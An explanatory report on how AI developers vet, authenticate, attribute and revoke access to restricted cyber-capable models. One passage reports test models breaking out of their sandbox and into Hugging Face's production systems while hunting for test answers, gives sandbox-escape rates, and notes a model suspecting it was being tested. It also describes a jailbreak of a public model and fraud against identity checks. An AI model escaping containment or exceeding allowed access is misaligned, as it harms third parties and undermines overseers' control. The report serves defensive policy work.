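# Access controls for AI models with hazardous cyber capability: identifying users, short-lived credentials, device checks and revocation

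## What a restricted cyber model is and what its access controls must achieve

A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with weaker safeguards, that only approved users may run because others could use it to cause harm. In 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI each released such models to selected security teams. The models find flaws in software (vulnerabilities) and write code that takes advantage of them (exploits). Defenders want this skill so that they can fix their own systems before they are attacked, and attackers want it to break into those systems. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may use what, and the developers use it to try to give defenders these models while keeping them from attackers.

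The worry is based on what these models have already done. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control of the machine. Seven months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model, on the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws*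 (2026).

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across multiple well-protected systems, without a human directing each step. A dangerous capability does not by itself make a model restricted, since GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach this level, is on general release.

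### What exactly is restricted

A restricted model can share its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with a generally available one. Of Anthropic's current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all customers and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model. They differ in the safeguards around them.

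Those safeguards are mostly classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. When Anthropic launched the first such pair in June 2026, a request that triggered Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier went to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told of the switch. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around them. More than 95% of early sessions never triggered the switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed much as Mythos did.

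OpenAI uses more layers of safeguards, some that screen requests outside the model and others that are refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an experiment that separates their effects. The company assembled requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits, and counted how many each version completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all its safeguards and 2.0% with the outer screening lifted for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further for security work, completed 95.0%. Lifting the screening therefore made little difference for these requests, and OpenAI had to restrict a separately trained model as well as the setting that lifts the screening.

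Extra training can also add skill. GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including ones that Astra did not refuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

When the restriction is a setting on an account, an intruder can use the restricted model by stealing an approved customer's sign-in, without copying weights out of a guarded data centre. An attacker can also bypass the restriction without stealing an account by using a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards of the public version. One jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Access controls don't prevent such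 jailbreaks because they guard only the restricted version.

A developer can also keep the model to itself and give customers only the results. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model. Its product Claude Security runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns findings and suggested patches, and the customer cannot ask for anything else. This suits a company that wants its code scanned, but it is of little use to a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission and needs to direct the work.

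### From fifty partners to open applications

Anthropic hand-picked the organisations in Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received Mythos Preview, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI named the first organisations in its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 16 April. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

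On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the extension, said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. One week later Anthropic judged its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The shutdown also came in June.

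OpenAI expanded its program under the name Daybreak and released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, according to its *Daybreak* (2026). On 10 August it split the program into two access tiers, levels of approval that determine which models a user gets and which safeguards the developer relaxes. Daybreak Blue covered defensive work on general models, and Daybreak Red added the specially trained models. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed Astra because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

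Anthropic followed on 6 October, introducing three tiers in its Cyber Verification Program and moving the Glasswing members into the highest. GPT-6 Cyber became available to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

In April a developer could know its restricted users more or less by name. By October an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport could apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. Anthropic expects the number of users to keep growing, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber tools. A developer cannot know that many users personally, so it has to rely on ordinary access controls.

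### One request, step by step

Suppose a supplier announces a flaw in the remote-access software that an electricity company's engineers use. A security analyst at the company wants to use a restricted model to work out whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on the company's own installation, and Anthropic has approved the company's application to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Under the program's rules of 6 October 2026, approval does not take effect automatically for a company that uses the developer console. An administrator must first assign the program to a workspace, a compartment of the company's account with its own members, and add the analyst to it.

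She types her work email address. This is identification, a claim to be a particular account holder, which anyone could make. The next step, authentication, tests that claim. She touches the fingerprint reader on her laptop to unlock a passkey, a cryptographic key used to answer a challenge from the service. Passkeys and passwords are both credentials, which are anything a person or program presents to prove it may have access.

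So that the analyst doesn't have to use her passkey for every question, the service opens a session, a period in which it treats her as signed in. It gives her browser a token, which is a string of data that the browser attaches to each request. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies one after she signs in can use her session without the passkey.

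Her request now reaches the service, which must decide whether her account is allowed to do what she asks. This decision is called authorisation, and it can fail even when authentication succeeds. Anthropic's advice to approved customers who still run into blocks lists such failures: the administrator may not have assigned the access, the user may be in the wrong workspace, or the work may fall outside the tier.

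The analyst later wants to run the check every night from a script, which can't provide a fingerprint. The traditional solution is an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each call to the application programming interface (API), the channel through which software reaches the model. Anyone with a copy of the key can use it, and if several colleagues' scripts share one key, their requests look alike to the developer.

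These controls should log which account or key sent each request, when, and with what result. When a call to GPT-6 Cyber keeps failing, OpenAI asks the customer for the model's name, the exact error, the request's identifier, and the time and time zone. Support staff can use those details to search for a single event among many. Someone investigating a suspected theft would want the same details, plus the name of the person using the account or key.

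Older corporate networks put a firewall around the office and largely trusted whatever was inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2020 as Special Publication 800-207, describes an alternative in which being on a particular network earns no trust. The system judges each request on the requester's identity, the state of the device and the context, such as the sensitivity of the resource and whether the behaviour looks normal. The analyst gets the same scrutiny at her desk as in a hotel, and an intruder who has taken over an office printer is not trusted just because the printer is inside the firewall.

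Location can still count as one piece of evidence among several. In November 2026, OpenAI's setup for GPT-6 Cyber included an allowlist of network addresses from which requests may come, in addition to a valid key and a project with the right access. The allowlist stops a thief who tries a stolen key at home but not one who works through a hijacked computer inside the company, so it cannot replace the other checks.

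Zero trust is harder to apply to a hosted model than to a company's own payroll system, because two organisations each hold part of the evidence. The electricity company manages the laptop, while Anthropic runs the model and may know very little about the laptop. For its higher tiers, Anthropic therefore asks customers to attest that they control the devices their staff use. This is a self-declaration, a customer's own statement that a control is in place, so its reliability depends on the customer's diligence.

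### Who the controls have to stop

The familiar attacker is an outsider with a stolen credential. The service treats any request that carries the analyst's token as hers, so it correctly finds that she is authorised but gives access to someone else. Defences must either make the stolen credential useless, by having it expire quickly or tying it to her device, or detect signs of misuse, such as her account appearing to be in use from two countries at once.

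A more patient attacker might apply for access by inventing a small testing firm or using the name of a real one. If the developer believes the application, the impostor passes every later control, because the passkey is genuine, the laptop is up to date, and the log accurately records the activity, though under a false identity. Only the identity check at the application stage can catch this. Anthropic's check includes photo identification, sometimes with a live selfie, and business registration details for organisations.

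After testing her own company's installation, the analyst herself could misuse the model by aiming the same prompt at a competitor's. OpenAI's rules forbid cyber activity "in excess of granted authorization", but the permitted and forbidden requests may be identical, and the developer often cannot see who owns the target machine. Better sign-in would not help, because she is the legitimate account holder. The pattern of her requests over time might reveal the misuse. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic says it keeps at least 30 days of traffic from its Fable and Mythos models by default because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests.

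A contractor can expose the model through carelessness alone. The electricity company might hire a firm to maintain the nightly script, and an engineer there might paste the API key into a shared file or run the job from a home computer. The company's own passkeys and managed laptops would not protect against either mistake. Access through third parties was a concern from the start. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment.

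The remaining opponent is an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. It may hold the analyst's credentials because she gave them to it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their cyber refusals reduced. With no thief or impostor involved, the models found vulnerabilities in the test environment, got onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the solutions to their test (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*).

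Newer models do better in this respect. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated space for running programs, and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, so these rates are weak evidence of how often escapes would happen in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models had, which makes its lower rate harder to interpret.

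In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-scope service alone 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. That is about one lapse in 1,400 attempts, and a security team running agents day and night could make that many attempts fairly soon. When tested with the instructions OpenAI supplies for deployment, GPT-6 Cyber had no lapses.

Against opponents this different, a developer and its customer need to be able to answer four questions about any use of the model, and to answer them from records:

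1. Who used it? A shared API key yields the name of a workspace. Per-user attribution, the ability to name the person responsible for any given request, takes more than that.
2. From what device? The analyst's managed laptop and a contractor's home computer can send identical requests.
3. For what purpose? This is the hardest of the four, because a log holds the words of a request and seldom the permission behind it.
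4. How soon can that access be stopped?

The last question is about revocation, the withdrawal of access already given. It is measured by exposure time, which runs from the first unauthorised use until the last credential that allows it stops working. Suppose a thief takes the analyst's laptop and starts using the model on Friday night. The company cancels her passkey and sessions on Monday morning but overlooks the API key in the nightly script until Wednesday, so the exposure time runs from Friday to Wednesday.

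## Deciding which organisations and people get access

Before the electricity company's analyst can use the model, the developer has to decide whether her company should have access. Anthropic and OpenAI both base that decision on differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier than attackers get it, or in a fuller form. The idea suits software flaws because an attacker who later gets an equally capable model gains nothing by finding a flaw once people have installed the patch for it. Anthropic described Project Glasswing as giving a small group time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

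The right size for the group is harder to settle. A small group works well for shared software, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who runs the software benefits, including people who would never pass vetting. But neither can test an electricity company's own network, where the weak point may be an old script or a badly configured gateway. That is a reason for wide access, and by August 2026 OpenAI wanted to equip "trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers used AI at scale. In May, some members of Congress had also written to the National Cyber Director. Their *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) requested a joint process with industry that would, among other things, expand controlled access for trusted defenders.

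At the same rate of vetting mistakes, a program that admits more organisations lets in more impostors. Suppose that one admitted organisation in a thousand is an impostor (the rate is invented). Glasswing had about 200 members in June, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, so at that rate it would probably contain no impostors. A program with 200,000 members would contain about 200. Each genuine member also adds staff accounts that a thief could steal.

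### Checking the person and the organisation

Under Anthropic's rules of 6 October 2026, applicants verify either as an individual or as a business. An individual needs an original government photo ID, such as a passport, and a phone with a camera, because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. The selfie makes it harder to use a found or bought passport. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* notes that Anthropic announced ID checks for some new Claude accounts in April 2026. The verification company Persona Identities runs these checks for Anthropic. According to Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, a user whose photo is blurry or whose document has expired can try again, and one who runs out of tries can contact Anthropic through an online form.

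An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number, and applies from an account on its own email domain if it has one. Only an owner or administrator of the account can submit the application, so the analyst could not enrol her company on her own. If the company has several Claude accounts, approval of one does not cover the others.

Individuals applying to OpenAI must be 18 or over and have a paid plan and a well-secured account before the identity check can begin. At a company, any user can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may then ask about the company's security expertise and planned defensive work. It also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, so a firm whose software thousands of others use presumably has an advantage over one that protects only itself. Signing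 a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee access.

OpenAI's help pages list topics that reviewers may ask about, but not which documents would be enough. Applicants therefore can't tell in advance whether they will qualify, but the omission also makes it harder for dishonest applicants to prepare the right papers. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its evidence requirements in detail.

### Checking the security work

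A valid passport and a registered company show who is applying, but not whether the applicant does security work. Anthropic asks applicants for Defense Access, its lowest tier, to describe what their team does and how they will use Claude. It requires no certificate or track record, which is partly why it can aim to answer within two days.

The middle tier, Red Team Access, allows much more offensive work. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Anthropic wants proof for this tier, and the kind of proof depends on the applicant. Several options involve CVE numbers, which identify known flaws in a public catalogue.

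| Applicant for Red Team Access | Evidence Anthropic asks for (October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Established testing firm | Any one of: authority to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams; a recent credit for finding a CVE; an accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm without any of those | All of: business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with offensive security certifications; a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
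| In-house red team | All of: proof of a security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; one sign of skill, such as certified staff or published research |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security program |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register or certification directory. It says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

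These proofs differ in strength. To earn an accreditation, a firm has to satisfy an outside body. A CVE credit shows only that the firm once found a flaw, and publicly available models have made flaws much easier to find, so this route has probably become easier for impostors too. A redacted test report comes from the applicant, and the redactions may hide what a reviewer would want to check. The company itself declares that it has someone approve each test in advance, but Anthropic won't know whether anyone followed that procedure before a particular test.

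Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest tier, Specialized Access, in depth. The tier is for teams that have permission to attack critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure that moves money between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and list the work they cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access.

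Applicants also attest to security controls, with more controls at higher tiers. For the upper two tiers, these include background checks, which the customer carries out on its own staff.

### Assigning a tier and limiting the users

Anthropic's three tiers all include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2, but higher tiers relax more of the safeguards. OpenAI's tiers also determine which models a customer can use.

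| Level | Who can apply | What it opens up | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | None by default | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None set |
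| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | None published | None published |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | None published | None published |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber | None published | None published |

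In late November 2026, an independent researcher approved for Anthropic's Defense tier could use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards. A researcher approved for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but had the same safeguards as any other customer on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, because relaxing those requires Daybreak Red. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on the original GPT-6 Astra to Blue.

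An organisation with access to Daybreak Red needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI verifies the required security setup before anyone can use the model. Anthropic accepts an organisation's own statement that it has controls such as background checks. However, Anthropic's developer console checks the settings for API keys, and a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements.

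Anthropic's review times are targets, and in October it said that high demand was making Red Team reviews take longer than two weeks. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets it while the review continues. Anyone Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, which helps honest applicants who applied from the wrong account but also lets an impostor try again with more convincing documents.

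The user limits apply to each approved organisation. Every administrator of the organisation's developer console counts towards the limit, including those who never run a security test. If the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the program's access until it is back within the limit. This gives the organisation a reason to have few administrators. For the two upper tiers, it may add only members of the team named in its application.

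However, Anthropic does not ask the company to reapply for each new user. An in-house team gives its name, lead and approximate headcount, and a company administrator then decides who fits that description. Anthropic has checked the organisation and the applicant, but it relies on the company to choose the other 74. The limit reduces the damage if the company chooses badly. Defense Access has no such limit by default, and on Anthropic's Team plan, approval extends to every user in the organisation, whatever their job. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until administrators turn it on for chosen roles and projects.

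In both programs, the developer sells the product, writes the access criteria and judges the applicants. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that developers can set tiers quickly but lack independent verification. They would have an outside body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the tiers and the evidence each one requires. They reject purely statutory thresholds as slow and coarse. The US government also helps review applications, but only for Specialized access, the smallest tier.

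### The defenders left outside

An independent researcher who earns bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reports of flaws) can use Anthropic's Defense tier to confirm that a flaw is real. Exploit development requires the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. Someone who works alone could register a business, but without a CVE credit or another listed proof, the business would need two certified testers and a year of history. OpenAI also closes Daybreak Red to individual applicants, apart from some existing exceptions.

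These limits make defenders' work harder. In August 2026 Axios reported that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that, three months later, some researchers were complaining that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them worse off than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards.

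Defenders outside the United States also face obstacles to access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and a foreign grid operator that wants Specialized Access must pass a review involving the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues that shutting allies out would harm the United States. In Japan, for example, American military bases depend on local power, water and communications, so a vulnerable Japanese utility also weakens American defence.

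The best-known protest was an open letter that a group of security leaders published on 14 June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The letter asked the government to lift the export controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised it, and it had nearly 150 signatures within two days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories agreed that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but said they were "not uniquely good". Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, reported their estimate that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. If so, the order took a tool away from defenders while doing little to stop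 a capable adversary.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and signed the letter, had read the research paper that prompted the order, and her account of it appears in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that test whether a patch works. Moussouris argued that these were defensive requests, and that a model unable to answer them would also be worse at fixing bugs. If the wording of a request doesn't separate attackers from defenders, a developer has to look at who is asking, so in one respect her argument supports vetting people.

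The signatories were objecting to a government order that had removed even the public model, and they did not ask developers to stop vetting customers. But they argued that withholding something attackers can get elsewhere hurts only defenders, and that reasoning applies to any restriction.

The case for restricting a model depends partly on what attackers can get elsewhere, and it is weaker while models of similar strength are easier to reach. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes an attempt by the Chinese developer Zhipu to copy the cyber skills of American models by training on their answers. Zhipu tried Fable first but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which it considered less well protected.

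Developers have responded to excluded defenders mainly by widening access in stages. Anthropic opened its Defense tier, with Mythos, to individuals on 6 October, six months after it announced Glasswing. This was a real concession, but six months is a long wait if rival models are only months behind. Defenders who applied late or not at all may already have lost much of the promised head start.

The companies also offer help that doesn't require the defender to hold an account. OpenAI lets firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike use its restricted models on behalf of their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that the partner keeps the access to the model, agrees the limits of the work with the customer and reviews the findings. A hospital with no red team could benefit more from this than from an account it lacks the staff to use. This arrangement does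 little for an independent researcher who needs to direct the model herself.

In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, having already given $4 million to open-source security groups through Glasswing. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for Daybreak members who protect critical infrastructure such as water systems. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of users Anthropic foresaw in June, so most of those users are probably still waiting for access.

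### Where vetting fails

An attacker can gain control of a verified account even when the identity check is genuine. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that tricked people into completing real identity checks, captured their documents and verified sessions, and then used those sessions as its own. A selfie does not prevent this, because the passport's rightful owner is in front of the camera. The check establishes only who was present at the time, so the developer needs other controls to establish who uses the account afterwards. The same operation tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

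Company records can also mislead. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to itself to run a service that resold access to American models. A registration number would have confirmed that the shell company existed, but not who controlled it. Anthropic requires a small testing firm to be at least a year old and show evidence of recent work, which makes using a shell company slower and more expensive, although an applicant could still buy an existing firm.

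Other attackers rely on having many accounts. The best figures on this come from distillation, training one model on another's answers, which needs a huge number of requests and therefore many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and opened new ones as Anthropic banned the old. Anthropic said that security research programs were among the routes fraudsters exploited most often, and that it had tightened verification for those programs.

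The problem continued after that February report. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Anthropic wrote to US officials about almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to operators at Alibaba and which had sent 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba had no comment. In September Anthropic described one Alibaba pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and said that when it banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. It also counted 5,380 accounts that served Moonshot, more than 1,500 that served Xiaomi and 273 that served Zhipu. The reports cover overlapping periods, so their totals can't be added together.

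All of these campaigns used models on general release. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were open only to approved customers. That is encouraging, but Anthropic may have missed some attempts, and the approved group was small at the time. Many more people have been able to apply since October.

Photo ID checks make bulk fraud more expensive but do not rule it out. The Russian-speaking operation had automated the process of passing other online services' identity checks and kept a stock of verified accounts for later use. On ordinary accounts, Anthropic can demand ID when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. But by the time Anthropic asks, the fraudster has already been using the model. The Cyber Verification Program requires identification before relaxing any safeguards, which is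 the better order for a restricted model.

The developer can also get the check itself wrong. By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had found and corrected a technical fault in its verification process for individuals, and had removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and told those users to verify again. OpenAI did not explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check.

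The users were at a disadvantage when they reapplied, because OpenAI judges new applications by its current rules and does not promise to restore anyone's access. Since 1 October, those rules have required individuals to own a hardware security key. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, which stops an impostor from talking an employee into an exception. But if OpenAI makes a mistake, a researcher could lose access in the middle of an investigation, and support staff could not restore it.

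## Linking every request to a named person

A developer knows from vetting which companies it has admitted. When a request from one of them later looks suspicious, it has to be traced to the employee who sent it, which requires combining the developer's records with the company's.

### From employee record to request ID

For the electricity company's analyst, the chain starts with her employee record, which contains her name, job and staff number. The company's sign-in system links that record to a work account. When she signs in to the model, the developer matches the work account to a user in its own system and checks that this user belongs to an approved workspace (the equivalent in OpenAI's API is a project). Each request arrives with a credential, such as her session token, and receives its own ID. An investigator follows the same links backwards, from the request ID to the credential,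 the user, the work account and the employee.

A request may be traceable only to an organisation or project. For example, the details that OpenAI requests about a failed API call include the organisation and project IDs, but none of them identifies a person.

The identifier that links a request to a person should stay the same over time. Email addresses are a poor choice because people change their names and companies reassign old addresses. Anthropic does not let users change an account's email address, so an analyst who changes her surname may keep signing in under the old one. Anthropic also treats a company's Claude account and its developer console account as separate organisations. The same analyst can appear in both, so the company needs something like her staff number to connect the two records.

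Shared logins can link requests to the wrong person. If two testers use one account, the developer's log records both testers' requests under the account holder's name, and an investigator may confidently blame the wrong one. User limits give teams a reason to share logins. Anthropic's Red Team tier allows 75 users, so a 76th tester may be tempted to borrow a colleague's login.

### Twenty-five people and one key

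Suppose 25 people at the electricity company have copies of one API key from an OpenAI project. At 14:07 on a Tuesday, one of them uses it to attack a server that belongs to another firm. OpenAI can trace the request to the key and the project, which leaves 25 suspects. The company can shorten the list by adding records of its own (the numbers here are invented):

| Evidence | Who holds it | Suspects left |
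|---|---|---|
| The key and the project | OpenAI | 25 |
| Who was signed in to the company's network at 14:07 | The company | 14 |
| The network address the request came from, which belongs to one of two offices | OpenAI has the address, the company knows the office | 6 |
| A different identifier for each user, sent with every request | OpenAI has the identifier, the company knows the name | 1 |

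The time and address of a request can only rule people out, and they can rule out the person who sent it. For example, someone who started a script before going home would not be signed in when it sent a request at 14:07. The user identifier alone shows who sent it.

OpenAI's API has an optional field, `safety_identifier`, for linking a request to a person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends filling it with a hash (a code that a one-way function produces from text) of the person's username or email address. Anthropic has a similar field, `user_id`, and its developer reference tells customers to enter a random or hashed code, never a name, email address or phone number.

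Customers have a reason to supply these codes even when they don't have to. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the codes let OpenAI block one user instead of the whole organisation. This blocking currently applies to suspicious biology and chemistry requests, so a security team cannot assume that its requests would be handled the same way. OpenAI also cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct.

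The identifier is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. In this example all 25 people hold the key, and any of them could leave the field blank or enter a colleague's code. The company could give each person a separate credential or move the key to a gateway. A gateway is a server that signs each user in, adds the right identifier and passes the request on, so users don't need the key themselves.

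If a gateway is badly configured and forwards everyone's traffic under one identity, requests can no longer be traced to named people. OpenRouter runs a gateway to many companies' models. According to OpenRouter's *User tracking*, requests without a user identifier all reach the model provider under a single identity for the account, and a block that one person triggers can affect everyone on the account. Cloudflare's *Custom metadata* describes a gateway that can record the signed-in user's ID, but not for requests made with a service token, a credential that belongs to a program. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock lets customers attach their own labels to a request. Amazon's example labels the team, environment and test case, so from these labels alone an investigator could trace the request only to a team.

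A gateway should also save the request ID that the provider returns. Without it, the company and the provider can match their logs only by timestamp, which is unreliable when 25 people are sending requests at once.

### What each kind of access reveals

How much the provider can find out by itself depends largely on how the customer's administrator grants access. Anthropic has Claude Enterprise administrators create a custom role and choose which groups receive it. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a similar role system for people who sign in to the company's coding agent, Codex, with a ChatGPT account. Both companies' APIs organize access by compartment instead of by role.

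| Way in (late 2026) | Who gets access | What the provider can tell | What only the customer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | Users with the chosen role | Which user account sent the request | Whether the account holder was the one using it |
| Codex with a ChatGPT sign-in | Users with the chosen role | Which user account sent the request | Whether the account holder was the one using it |
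| Claude API | Members and programs in an approved workspace | The workspace and the key or program account | Who was running the program |
| OpenAI API | Anyone with a key from an approved project | The project, the key and any user identifier | Who has the key, and whose identifier it is |
| Claude Team plan | Every user in the organisation | Which user account sent the request | Which users do security work |

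The same analyst can fall into two rows of the table on the same laptop, depending on how she signs in to Codex. If she signs in with ChatGPT, her access depends on her own role, and OpenAI can connect the request to her account. If she uses an API key, she gets whatever access the key's project has. A company that wants names in the provider's records should therefore tell its staff which way to sign in.

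On the Team plan, Anthropic can tell accounts apart, but every user has the access, so a request from the payroll department looks as legitimate as one from the security team. Anthropic advises customers to give access only to people who do security work, but Team plan customers cannot follow that advice.

Neither company lets customers turn on the relaxed safeguards in the default workspace or project. This helps attribution for service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, every service account automatically belongs to the default workspace. An administrator therefore has to add it to the approved workspace, and can then ask who is responsible for it.

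### Jobs that run with nobody signed in

The analyst is asleep when her script starts at two in the morning. A colleague may have edited the script since she wrote it, and someone else may have set the schedule. Because "user" is ambiguous here, the company needs to record the program that ran separately from the person responsible for it.

A service account identifies the program. Anthropic's service accounts have names but no email address, password or console login. Unlike an API key, which is only a credential, a service account is an identity that can have several credentials over time, so the log still shows the same account after the company replaces one. Under the rules of 6 October 2026, customers in Anthropic's two higher tiers must turn off API keys in the developer console, and Defense customers must do so from 15 December. Their programs can instead use workload identity federation,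 in which a program proves where it runs and receives a short-lived token for its service account.

This removes the copied key from the example of the 25 colleagues, but it does not identify the culprit. If all 25 can edit the nightly script, any of them can act through its service account. The provider's log would show which program made the request, but the company would have to check its own records to see who had changed the script.

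Federation can also merge several programs into one identity. OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference* says that one rule can accept many outside identities, such as every job whose name begins with the same prefix, and treat them all as one account. OpenAI suggests that customers who want clearer attribution use separate rules. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends a dedicated account for each application.

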